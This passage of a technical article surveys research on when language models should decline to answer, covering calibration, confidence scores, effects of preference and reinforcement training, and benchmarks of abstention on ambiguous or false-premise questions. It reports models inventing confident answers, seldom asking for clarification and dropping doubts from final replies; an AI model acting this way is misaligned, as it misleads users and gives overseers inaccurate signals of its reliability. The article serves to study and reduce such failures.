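where *R*₍ᵢ₎ is the share of errors among the *i* most confident answers. With ties broken at random, A averages 0.30 and B about 0.15. Even a perfect ranking, with all 70 right answers ahead of the 30 wrong ones, would score about 0.05, because the errors have to come in somewhere. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports the excess over a perfect ranking.

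The area under the curve gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels at which nobody would run the system. The curve is also drawn from answers already marked, while a business has to set its threshold before it sees new queries. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* tests thresholds set in advance with a separate measure, target calibration error. It sets the threshold to reach a chosen risk, measures the risk on new data, and averages the difference over a range of targets. An agent tuned for 5 per cent errors that makes 9 per cent in use is 4 percentage points off target, even if its curve is good.

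A business may find it easier to name a tolerable error rate than to put a cost on each error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that the same kind of rule is best whether the aim is to minimise cost, to answer as much as possible within a risk limit, or to err as little as possible at a required coverage. The system answers when its expected error is below some cut-off, declines when it is above, and may need to choose at random at the cut-off itself. If the airline tolerates 15 per cent errors from B, for example, B should answer all 60 of its confident questions and each of the other 40 with probability one sixth. On average, that adds nearly 7 answers and 4 errors, bringing the total to 10 errors in about 67 answers, or 15 per cent.

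Franc and colleagues stress that these rules only need a confidence score to put answers in the correct order. Good discrimination is therefore enough if a business sets its cut-off by checking a sample of marked answers. If it calculates the cut-off from costs and applies it directly, the score must also be calibrated.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a system could guarantee that it never errs on the queries it answers. They studied a simplified setting in which one of the candidate rules the system chooses among is perfectly correct. The best strategy there is to answer only when all the candidates that fit the training data give the same answer, rather than when confidence exceeds a threshold. If the number of candidates is finite, the system declines less as the training data grow, but if it is infinite, the system has to decline everything in some cases.

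### Where the confidence scores come from

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*_T | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_T₋₁)

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores whether or not they are true. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of about 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *T*-th root of the score, where *T* is the number of tokens. In this example, the correction brings the score back to 0.9.

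A worse problem is that the product measures the probability of a particular wording. A model asked to name the first US president may put almost all its probability on the right answer but split it between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by giving models multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability of each answer's letter. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of such questions, and calibration generally improved with size. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. The largest model was much better at comparing options than at rejecting them all, and it chose "none of the above" too rarely even when given 20 worked examples.

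Token probabilities can also cluster at the top of the scale. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7 per cent. Recalibration, which uses marked answers to convert raw scores into realistic ones, worked very well for GPT-4o, whose ECE afterwards was no higher than 4.8 per cent on any benchmark. However, if recalibration uses only the raw score, all the questions with a raw score of 1.0 will get the same new score, so no threshold can separate them.

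For answers in free text, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read off the probability of "true", which they call P(True). Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a similar question with a yes-or-no reply and ignore all other words:

confidence = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This requires only one extra token. In the 2022 experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50 per cent unless the prompt included examples. It improved on short questions when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts at the question.

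Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven question sets, using the letter or label probabilities for multiple choice and the yes-or-no method for the rest. Average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, so the confidence scores were informative, but they tended to cluster near zero or one. Calibration also varied widely between tasks for the same model. GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.016 on a test of common sense and 0.315 on trivia, so calling it "well calibrated" without naming the task would be misleading.

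Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate, before answering, the probability that it knows the answer, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they drew 30 answers from the model and used the share that were right as the target. After training on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage, where its estimates were consistently far too low. Training on that task as well raised the AUROC there to 0.85.

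P(IK) might have measured only how hard a question is for any model, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that, by this method, a model can also appear to know an answer when it is only guessing. If asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

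Another approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Suppose a passenger wants to know the weight limit for a cabin bag, and an agent's ten attempts include "8 kg", "eight kilos" and "8 kilograms" twice each, "10 kg" three times and "7 kg" once. Comparing the wordings makes the agent look confused. Semantic entropy, a measure that Xie and colleagues credit to Kuhn and co-workers, first groups the answers by meaning and then computes

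*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers with meaning *k*. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so *H* is about 0.90, against 1.56 if each wording counts separately. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

A model's answers can agree and still be wrong. If it learned an outdated baggage limit, it may repeat that limit in all ten attempts, giving an entropy of zero. Ten attempts also take about ten times as much computing as one, plus the work of comparing their meanings. Xie and colleagues add that sampling works particularly badly for models trained by reinforcement learning, because that training concentrates probability on a few answers.

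*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) presents a version for multiple choice that takes less computation. It asks each question once with the normal options and once with "I don't know" added, and counts any change of answer as an abstention. Across four small models and four sets of questions, this cut wrong answers from 40 to 20 per cent of all questions, but also discarded right answers on another 9 per cent. The models seldom chose "I don't know". In one test, a model moved 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to other options, so the added option worked mainly by disturbing answers that were already unstable. The gains shrank as accuracy rose, and a model already about 85 per cent right on one set gained nothing.

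The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage, as Rabanser and colleagues did with agents. This works for almost any task, and it is the only numerical score that a person reading the chat would normally see. The usual fault is overconfidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to train stated confidence directly.

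Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list further problems. The percentage a model states changes with the wording of the request, and there is no standard wording. It also depends both on whether the model has usable information about its uncertainty and on whether it can put that information into words, so a model may have good token probabilities and bad percentages, or the reverse. And chat models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own reply than in the same answer coming from the user. This is a problem for any system in which an agent reviews its own work, and a simple experiment would be to present the work as somebody else's.

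### What training does to confidence

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then turn it into a useful assistant through post-training. Post-training methods include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns a reward for replies that score well.

Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with models that had not been through post-training. In a side experiment, they tested one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its calibration looked very poor. A single temperature adjustment largely fixed this on three tests. The adjustment divides the model's raw scores for each option by a constant, here 2.5, before converting them to probabilities. On a question with two options, it turns 99 per cent confidence into about 86 per cent. *On Calibration of Modern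 Neural Networks* (2017) had already found this method surprisingly effective for earlier neural networks.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. GPT-4's confidence on part of MMLU closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was significantly worse afterwards. The report plots only calibration, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 had also become worse at ranking its answers or merely needed a temperature adjustment, like the model from 2022. Both results concern models that are now several generations old.

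Xie and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for right answers can make it overconfident. Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, and X is right 60 per cent of the time in the training data. If a model learns by imitation and gives X probability *q*, its penalty is −ln *q* when the answer is X and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is Y. The average penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6, which is the calibrated value. If the model instead gets 1 point for each right answer, its expected score is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty about an answer that is wrong 40 per cent of the time. They argue that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, has a similar effect.

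The argument for imitation holds only if the training data represent the questions the model will face. If most writers share a misconception, a model that imitates them faithfully will be confident in it.

Their experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model already trained with reinforcement learning, supports the explanation. Supervised fine-tuning cut the model's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, while further reinforcement learning or DPO made its confidence less reliable. But the fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gains could be much smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

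Other work also links DPO to worse calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model, measuring confidence by how often sampled answers shared the same meaning. The original and the fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but the version with DPO was significantly worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared training stages in four families of open models. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) was 9 percentage points higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

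The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is mixed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the open model Tülu 3 through its training and counted errors made with high confidence. These rose from 63 to 258, or from 0.28 to 1.16 per cent, at the supervised stage, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Answers were about the same length at each stage, so longer replies can't explain the increase. This doesn't flatly contradict Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model that was already overconfident, partly on its own correct answers, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the worst errors. But it does mean that it's too simple to say imitation improves calibration and reward training harms it.

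Another question is when to measure the confidence of a model that reasons at length before answering. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, the second by reinforcement learning, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a larger model supplies a target for every token. They computed confidence from how strongly the model's probabilities concentrated on a few tokens.

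Before any reasoning, the distilled version's confidence was the best guide to which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.64. The fine-tuned version scored 0.53 and the reinforcement-learning version 0.32, which is worse than chance. Reversing the reinforcement-learning version's confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.68, the highest of all, but someone would first have to use graded problems to discover that the scores were backwards.

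After the reasoning was complete, the order changed. Li and colleagues had each version attempt every problem many times and took the most common answer, either among all attempts or among the most confident tenth. Using only the most confident tenth raised the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent, but lowered accuracy by about 5 points for the other two. In the distilled version, wrong solutions became more confident than right ones in the later part of the reasoning, so a business that declined to answer when final confidence was low would have discarded the better answers.

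The study covers only one small model and only mathematics, but it shows that a threshold chosen for one version of a model at one point in its reasoning may be useless or harmful for the next version. The choice of questions also matters. Moon recalibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set, which worked worse than simply instructing the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

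A business therefore has to check calibration on its own queries, and again whenever the model changes. Developers publish little about calibration that it could start from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration, though all nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks.

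## Is doubting an answer the same as seeing that a question has none?

Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with whether its answers were right, so they normally use questions that have right answers. Suppose the airline's agent answers 1,000 such questions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 900 right, making it perfectly calibrated on the test. Then 50 passengers ask about the deadline for the bereavement refund that doesn't exist, and the agent tells each of them "ninety days", again with 90 per cent confidence. All 50 replies are wrong, but they don't affect the test result because the test contained no questions like these.

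The testers could add the 50 questions and mark every invented deadline as wrong. The agent would then be right on 900 of 1,050 questions, or about 86 per cent, and its calibration error would rise from zero to about 4 percentage points. Both figures still look good, even though the agent misleads every passenger who asks about the refund.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small language model that runs on people's own devices and found that it made up answers to 69 per cent of 110 questions with false premises. The model declined only 0.7 per cent of 150 answerable questions. Its confidence on ordinary factual questions was near 100 per cent almost regardless of accuracy. Better calibration would fix the made-up answers as well only if a model's confidence in its answer also depended on whether the question has one.

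### Doubt about the question and doubt about the model

In one maths problem, Marissa makes three quarters as many pounds of chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, and the solver must find how much they make together in 12 hours. The problem doesn't give either person's rate, so the best reply is to ask for one. Another question is which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. This has a single answer, and a model that doesn't know it should search the page's history or pass the question to someone who can.

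Both examples come from *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls the first kind of doubt data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. False premises belong with the first kind, but the agent should correct them instead of asking for more information. An agent that mixes up the two kinds wastes effort, for example by searching for a refund deadline that nobody set or asking a passenger to clarify a clear question.

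Statisticians make a similar distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. They usually call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) points out that this doesn't fit ambiguous questions very well, because the user can often clear up the ambiguity with one more sentence.

The same study describes a third reason for low confidence: a question can have many correct answers. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and a model is equally likely to name any of ten that do, each answer has a probability of only 0.1. A system that declined to answer whenever this probability was low would refuse a question that the model would almost certainly answer correctly.

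*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes a way to separate doubt about the question from doubt about the model. The method generates several clarified versions of the question and compares the model's answers. For example, a passenger's question about "my bag" could mean a cabin bag or a checked one. If the agent always answers 8 kg for a cabin bag and 23 kg for a checked bag, the doubt comes from the question. If its answer for the cabin bag varies between 8 and 10 kg, the doubt comes from the model. The method would probably miss the non-existent refund, because every clarified version could keep the false premise and get the same invented deadline.

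### What confidence in an answer measures

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether the same confidence scores can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered 240 or 300 questions from Yin and colleagues' SelfAware dataset. Half of the questions were unanswerable. Wagner recorded the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer and how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. One simple classifier used these two numbers to predict whether an answer was right, and another to predict whether the question was answerable.

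Wagner trained similar classifiers on each model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network after it has read the question. The table gives the AUROC of each classifier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Confidence: right or wrong? | Confidence: answerable? | Hidden state: right or wrong? | Hidden state: answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
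| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

In four of the five models, confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, but in all five it was a poor predictor of whether the question could be answered. On a standardised scale, Gemma's average confidence was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for replies to unanswerable questions. Rejecting low-confidence replies would therefore remove some answers to unanswerable questions, but the score would not distinguish them from wrong answers to answerable questions.

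Part of the problem may be that these models got only 28 to 42 per cent of the answerable questions right, so most of their answers to those questions were low-confidence mistakes. Suppose a model's confidence is higher for a right answer than for a reply to an unanswerable question 80 per cent of the time, but higher for a wrong answer than for such a reply only half the time. With 35 per cent accuracy, the model would have an AUROC for answerability of 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.61. With 95 per cent accuracy, the AUROC would be about 0.79, even if the model handled unanswerable questions in the same way.

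The almost perfect hidden-state results for answerability are partly an artefact of the SelfAware dataset. Its unanswerable questions are often philosophical and use different words from the answerable ones. A classifier that used only the words of the question, without any language model, had an AUROC of 0.87.

Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise, and Wagner used 500 of these and 500 ordinary ones. The words alone now gave an AUROC of only 0.59. The confidence classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as the others. The hidden-state classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.73, better but far below the earlier 0.99.

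On SelfAware, asking the models directly worked for some of them. When Wagner asked whether they could answer each question correctly, the AUROC for answerability was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but 0.59 to 0.66 for the Qwen models. On CREPE, the same prompt gave only 0.54 to 0.66. Asking whether the question had a false premise gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth.

Semantic entropy, which Wagner did not test, measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) had tested it earlier on Llama 2 models. In the versions trained on human feedback, its AUROC averaged 0.69 for correctness across five sets of questions, but was 0.60 for answerability on SelfAware. Counting hedge words such as "perhaps" worked better for answerability (0.75)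 than for correctness (0.53). These models are old, but the result suggests that a reply's wording can contain information about answerability that the differences between repeated answers do not.

A simpler approach is to tell the model to look out for false premises. Wagner tried this on Llama with 120 sound CREPE questions and 120 with false premises. Under the ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly objected to a premise. With the added instruction, it objected to 74 per cent of the false premises, but also to 57 per cent of the sound questions. One of its objections was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76 per cent of the false premises and 78 per cent of the sound questions, so the instruction made it object more often but did not help it tell the two kinds of question apart.

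Llama objected less often when the hidden-state classifier determined whether to add the instruction. It objected to 42 per cent of the questions with false premises and 14 per cent of the sound ones. If a quarter of all questions have false premises, as in CREPE, the share of objections that are justified would rise from about 30 per cent to 50 per cent. Even when the model rightly objects to a premise, its correction could be wrong.

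### Can a model tell why it should decline?

Ren and colleagues tested this directly with a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. Each of 18 models had to reason step by step without tools, then give an answer or reply "data uncertain" or "model uncertain". Questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or beyond anyone's knowledge counted as "data uncertain". Questions that had an answer the model failed to give counted as "model uncertain".

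The scores below are out of 100. A model scores higher on a label when it applies that label correctly to more questions and incorrectly to fewer.

| Model | Knowledge: data uncertain | Knowledge: model uncertain | Maths: data uncertain | Maths: model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
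| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On knowledge questions, all 18 models were better at spotting flawed questions than at admitting their own limits. In maths, several models, including four of the six in the table, showed the reverse, although Ren and colleagues treat the result on knowledge questions as the general pattern.

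Qwen3-235B Thinking, the version that reasons at length, was slightly more accurate in maths than the Instruct version, at 80.0 against 78.9 per cent. But its model-uncertainty score fell to zero, meaning it no longer recognised its own failures. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning teaches models to expect a solution, so when they can't find one they attribute the failure to the question. Thinking doesn't always have this effect. In the smaller Qwen3-32B, it lowered the score in maths but raised it from 55.2 to 65.0 on knowledge questions.

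Ren and colleagues read through the errors and found that models often declined for the wrong reason. On the chocolate problem, models tended to introduce letters for the missing rates and then cite their own inability to work them out. They called the Wikipedia question vague, though it was clear. The two models checked on one dataset declined about as many questions when asked for a reason as when "I don't know" was the only alternative to answering.

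The scores need to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declines a question it could have solved also gets credit for admitting a limit. The data-uncertain label also covers questions that need different responses. Asking the user for clarification would not help much with one of them, "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?"

Models can learn to make the distinction better. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, some of which lacked information and some of which were too hard for it, and rewarded it for correct answers and correct labels. Its model-uncertainty score rose from 18.7 to 60.8 in maths and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge questions, with almost no change in accuracy.

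### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Even a model that recognises a problem with a question may not mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models: GPT-4.1 and older OpenAI models, two Claude 3.5 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The models answered 1,000 questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each question was ambiguous. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", since different actresses starred in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

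When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models identified between 55 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 identified only 15 per cent. But when answering, the models asked a clarifying question on just 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Most asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent, although a passage about one version of *Annie* doesn't show which version the user meant.

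The "knowing" in the title somewhat overstates how well the models told ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o called 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62 per cent of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 70 and 68 per cent, which is little better than labelling them at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished them best, with rates of 55 and 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

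So the models recognize these questions poorly and also have a strong habit of answering anyway. Su and Cardie blame the habit on training that rewards answers people find helpful, but they did not test this explanation. Their prompt also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking questions. Agents that can ask a user for missing details during a task are a separate case.

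People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person gave another instructions for building something. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on the meaning they thought most likely. One builder misunderstood "the same thing" and later had to mirror a lot of work. Guessing is often quicker when a mistake is easy to fix, but an agent about to cancel a family's flights has much more reason to ask.

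### Could one good score do both jobs?

In theory, a single score could be enough to decide whether to answer. Let *a* be the probability that a question has an answer, and *r* the probability that the model's answer is right if it has one. The overall probability of being right is then

*p* = *a* × *r*.

If an invented answer does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the agent only needs to compare *p* with the correctness threshold. It should decline at *p* = 0.5 if the threshold is 0.8, whatever the reason for the doubt.

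The score *p* does not determine what to do next, though. When *p* is 0.5, the agent should check whether the refund exists if *a* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, but look up the rule if *a* is 1 and *r* is 0.5. The score is also not enough if inventing a refund does more harm than misquoting a baggage limit.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, made the case for a single score when questions may be ambiguous. They write the probability of an answer as a sum over the possible meanings of the question:

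P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | meaning) × P(meaning | question)

If "my bag" is equally likely to mean a cabin bag or a checked one, and the agent is 95 per cent sure of each weight limit, the probability that "8 kg" is correct is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 would decline to give that answer without labelling the question ambiguous.

Cole and colleagues estimated confidence by sampling ten answers from a model and counting how many matched its main answer. They found this more reliable overall than the model's own probability for the answer, especially on ambiguous questions. Yet none of their methods could reliably identify which questions were ambiguous. The best was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for calling every question ambiguous. These results support using one score to decide whether to answer, but not to decide what clarifying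 question to ask.

The approach also depends on the model considering more than one meaning. *Why Don't You Know?* tested this with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set had one version with a single right answer, one with several, and one missing a crucial detail. In one pair, the first question asks which club first won the European Cup, Cup Winners' Cup and UEFA Cup, and the second asks only which club first won "all three of those tournaments". The study counted any definite answer to an underspecified question as wrong, even if it matched the original question's answer.

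The five models asked for the missing detail in at most 3.5 per cent of cases, though the prompt told them to give only a short answer. They usually settled on one reading and answered consistently. Their measured uncertainty was therefore lower on these questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong, so the uncertainty scores were less likely to flag them.

GPT-4.1's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well on the clear questions, with an AUROC of 0.921. Adding the underspecified questions cut this to 0.662. GPT-4.1 had answered 94.8 per cent of the clear questions correctly, so the low accuracy that complicates Wagner's results can't explain the drop. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 in *Why Don't You Know?*, confidence scores also worked less well on the mixed questions. But the probability of GPT-4.1's whole answer worked about equally well on both sets,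 with an AUROC of 0.722 on the clear questions and 0.729 on the mixture. Stated confidence therefore went from being the best score on the clear questions to one of the worse ones on the mixture.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that uncertainty predicted errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Adding a separate estimate of ambiguity improved error prediction for all the model families they tested. An uncertainty score alone was nearly useless for detecting ambiguity, with an AUROC of about 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B on the main dataset.

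The extra information about answerability can also come from a model's output, if one measures how close the model came to declining instead of how sure it was of its answer. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) told two models to answer SQuAD 2.0 questions from a passage and to give a fixed reply if the passage didn't contain the answer. They used the probability of that reply to decide which answers to withhold. The final scores were 81.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 78.1 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 82.7 and 78.9 with hidden states. This result only covers whether a passage contains an answer, which is easier to check than whether a refund exists anywhere.

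Wagner compared policies for deciding when to answer and when to decline. Each policy could let through at most 15 per cent of the unanswerable questions and at most 50 per cent of the wrong answers, and a statistical check on separate data tested whether it met those limits. On Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on confidence alone kept 31 per cent of the right answers. Separate thresholds for confidence and answerability kept 75 per cent, and a single score trained on both signals kept 81 per cent. All three policies passed the check.

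The combined score also did best on Gemma, but it failed the check on the three Qwen models. On the largest of these, separate thresholds passed and kept 47 per cent of the right answers. The samples were tiny, with only 16 right answers in the Llama test, so the difference between 75 and 81 per cent is one question. A business that only wants to filter answers could reasonably try either method, but one whose agent must also choose between correcting the passenger and searching for the rule should keep the two scores separate.

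## How often do current models answer what they should decline?

A dog's owner tells a chatbot that the vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and asks how much to give the dog. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so the chatbot should ask for it. The example comes from *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models in 2025 on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Seventeen of the datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, came from earlier research. The researchers built the other three by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. For example, a problem about a baker's sales might be reduced to "How much did she earn?"

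The main score is recall, which is how often the model abstained on questions that called for it. The definition of abstaining is generous and includes replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question. Even so, recall ranged from almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions, to nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows. An average over such different datasets would be a poor guide for a hospital or an airline.

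Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to average recall.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were worse at abstaining than the models they were built from. The researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24 per cent on average, and it fell even on maths and science problems, which the extra training was meant to improve. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. The working often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so longer reasoning may not have this effect in every model.

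The study also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised recall, but recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training examples included few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall.

Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning models in general, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The scoring is also imprecise, because a small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgements matched human labels on only 88 per cent of a sample. If it misjudged 12 per cent of abstentions and 12 per cent of answers, a model that abstains on 90 per cent of the questions would be recorded as abstaining on about 80 per cent, and one that abstains on 10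 per cent would be recorded at about 20 per cent. Such errors make models look more alike than they are, though a large benefit from scale would still have been visible.

### Maths problems with a missing condition

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Liu, Liu and colleagues studied how reasoning models respond when they fail to abstain. One unanswerable problem asks for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)]. The original problem defined *a* ⊗ *b* as *a*²/*b*, but the altered version says only that ⊗ combines two nonzero numbers. In one failed reply, the model treated ⊗ as addition and answered 0.

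Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters attempted 1,000 problems of this kind, most of them adapted from competitions. The prompt contained instructions to make no extra assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information. Each reply could be up to 10,000 tokens long.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
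| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

The models failed to abstain on 48 to 82 per cent of the problems, but gave a false answer to only 17 to 29 per cent. In the other failures, they repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, which wastes time and money but doesn't mislead anybody. AbstentionBench, by contrast, cut the reasoning off after 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer, even from models that were repeating themselves.

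The larger model in each family did somewhat better here, unlike in AbstentionBench. Problem difficulty seems to matter more than model size. On 300 easier word problems, Qwen3-14B abstained 82 per cent of the time and R1-Distill-Llama-8B 31 per cent.

Liu and colleagues then went back to the failed runs, interrupted them partway through and asked for an immediate answer. When interrupted, models correctly said "I don't know" on 19 to 47 per cent of the problems for which they had originally invented an answer, and on 53 to 85 per cent of those on which they had reached no conclusion. But the researchers interrupted each run repeatedly, which gave the model several chances to decline. At the average interruption, models declined on only 6 to 37 per cent of the first group of problems and 10 to 28 per cent of the second.

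The researchers also asked the interrupted models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and between 81 and 99 per cent of the explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the models had already noticed the flaw, because the researchers had now told them there was one. A student told that an exam question contains a mistake will usually find it, even if they hadn't noticed it before.

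A classifier based on the models' hidden states avoids this difficulty. By the end of the reasoning, it distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80 per cent accuracy for most of the models. Liu and colleagues used it to trigger a strict instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if anything was missing. On 284 unanswerable problems that people had checked, this raised abstention by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 21 to 74 per cent, while the model's accuracy on 284 answerable ones fell only from 70 to 67 per cent. The models' internal states therefore contain useful information about answerability that is missing from their replies, at least in this narrow area of maths.

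### What the hallucination rate leaves out

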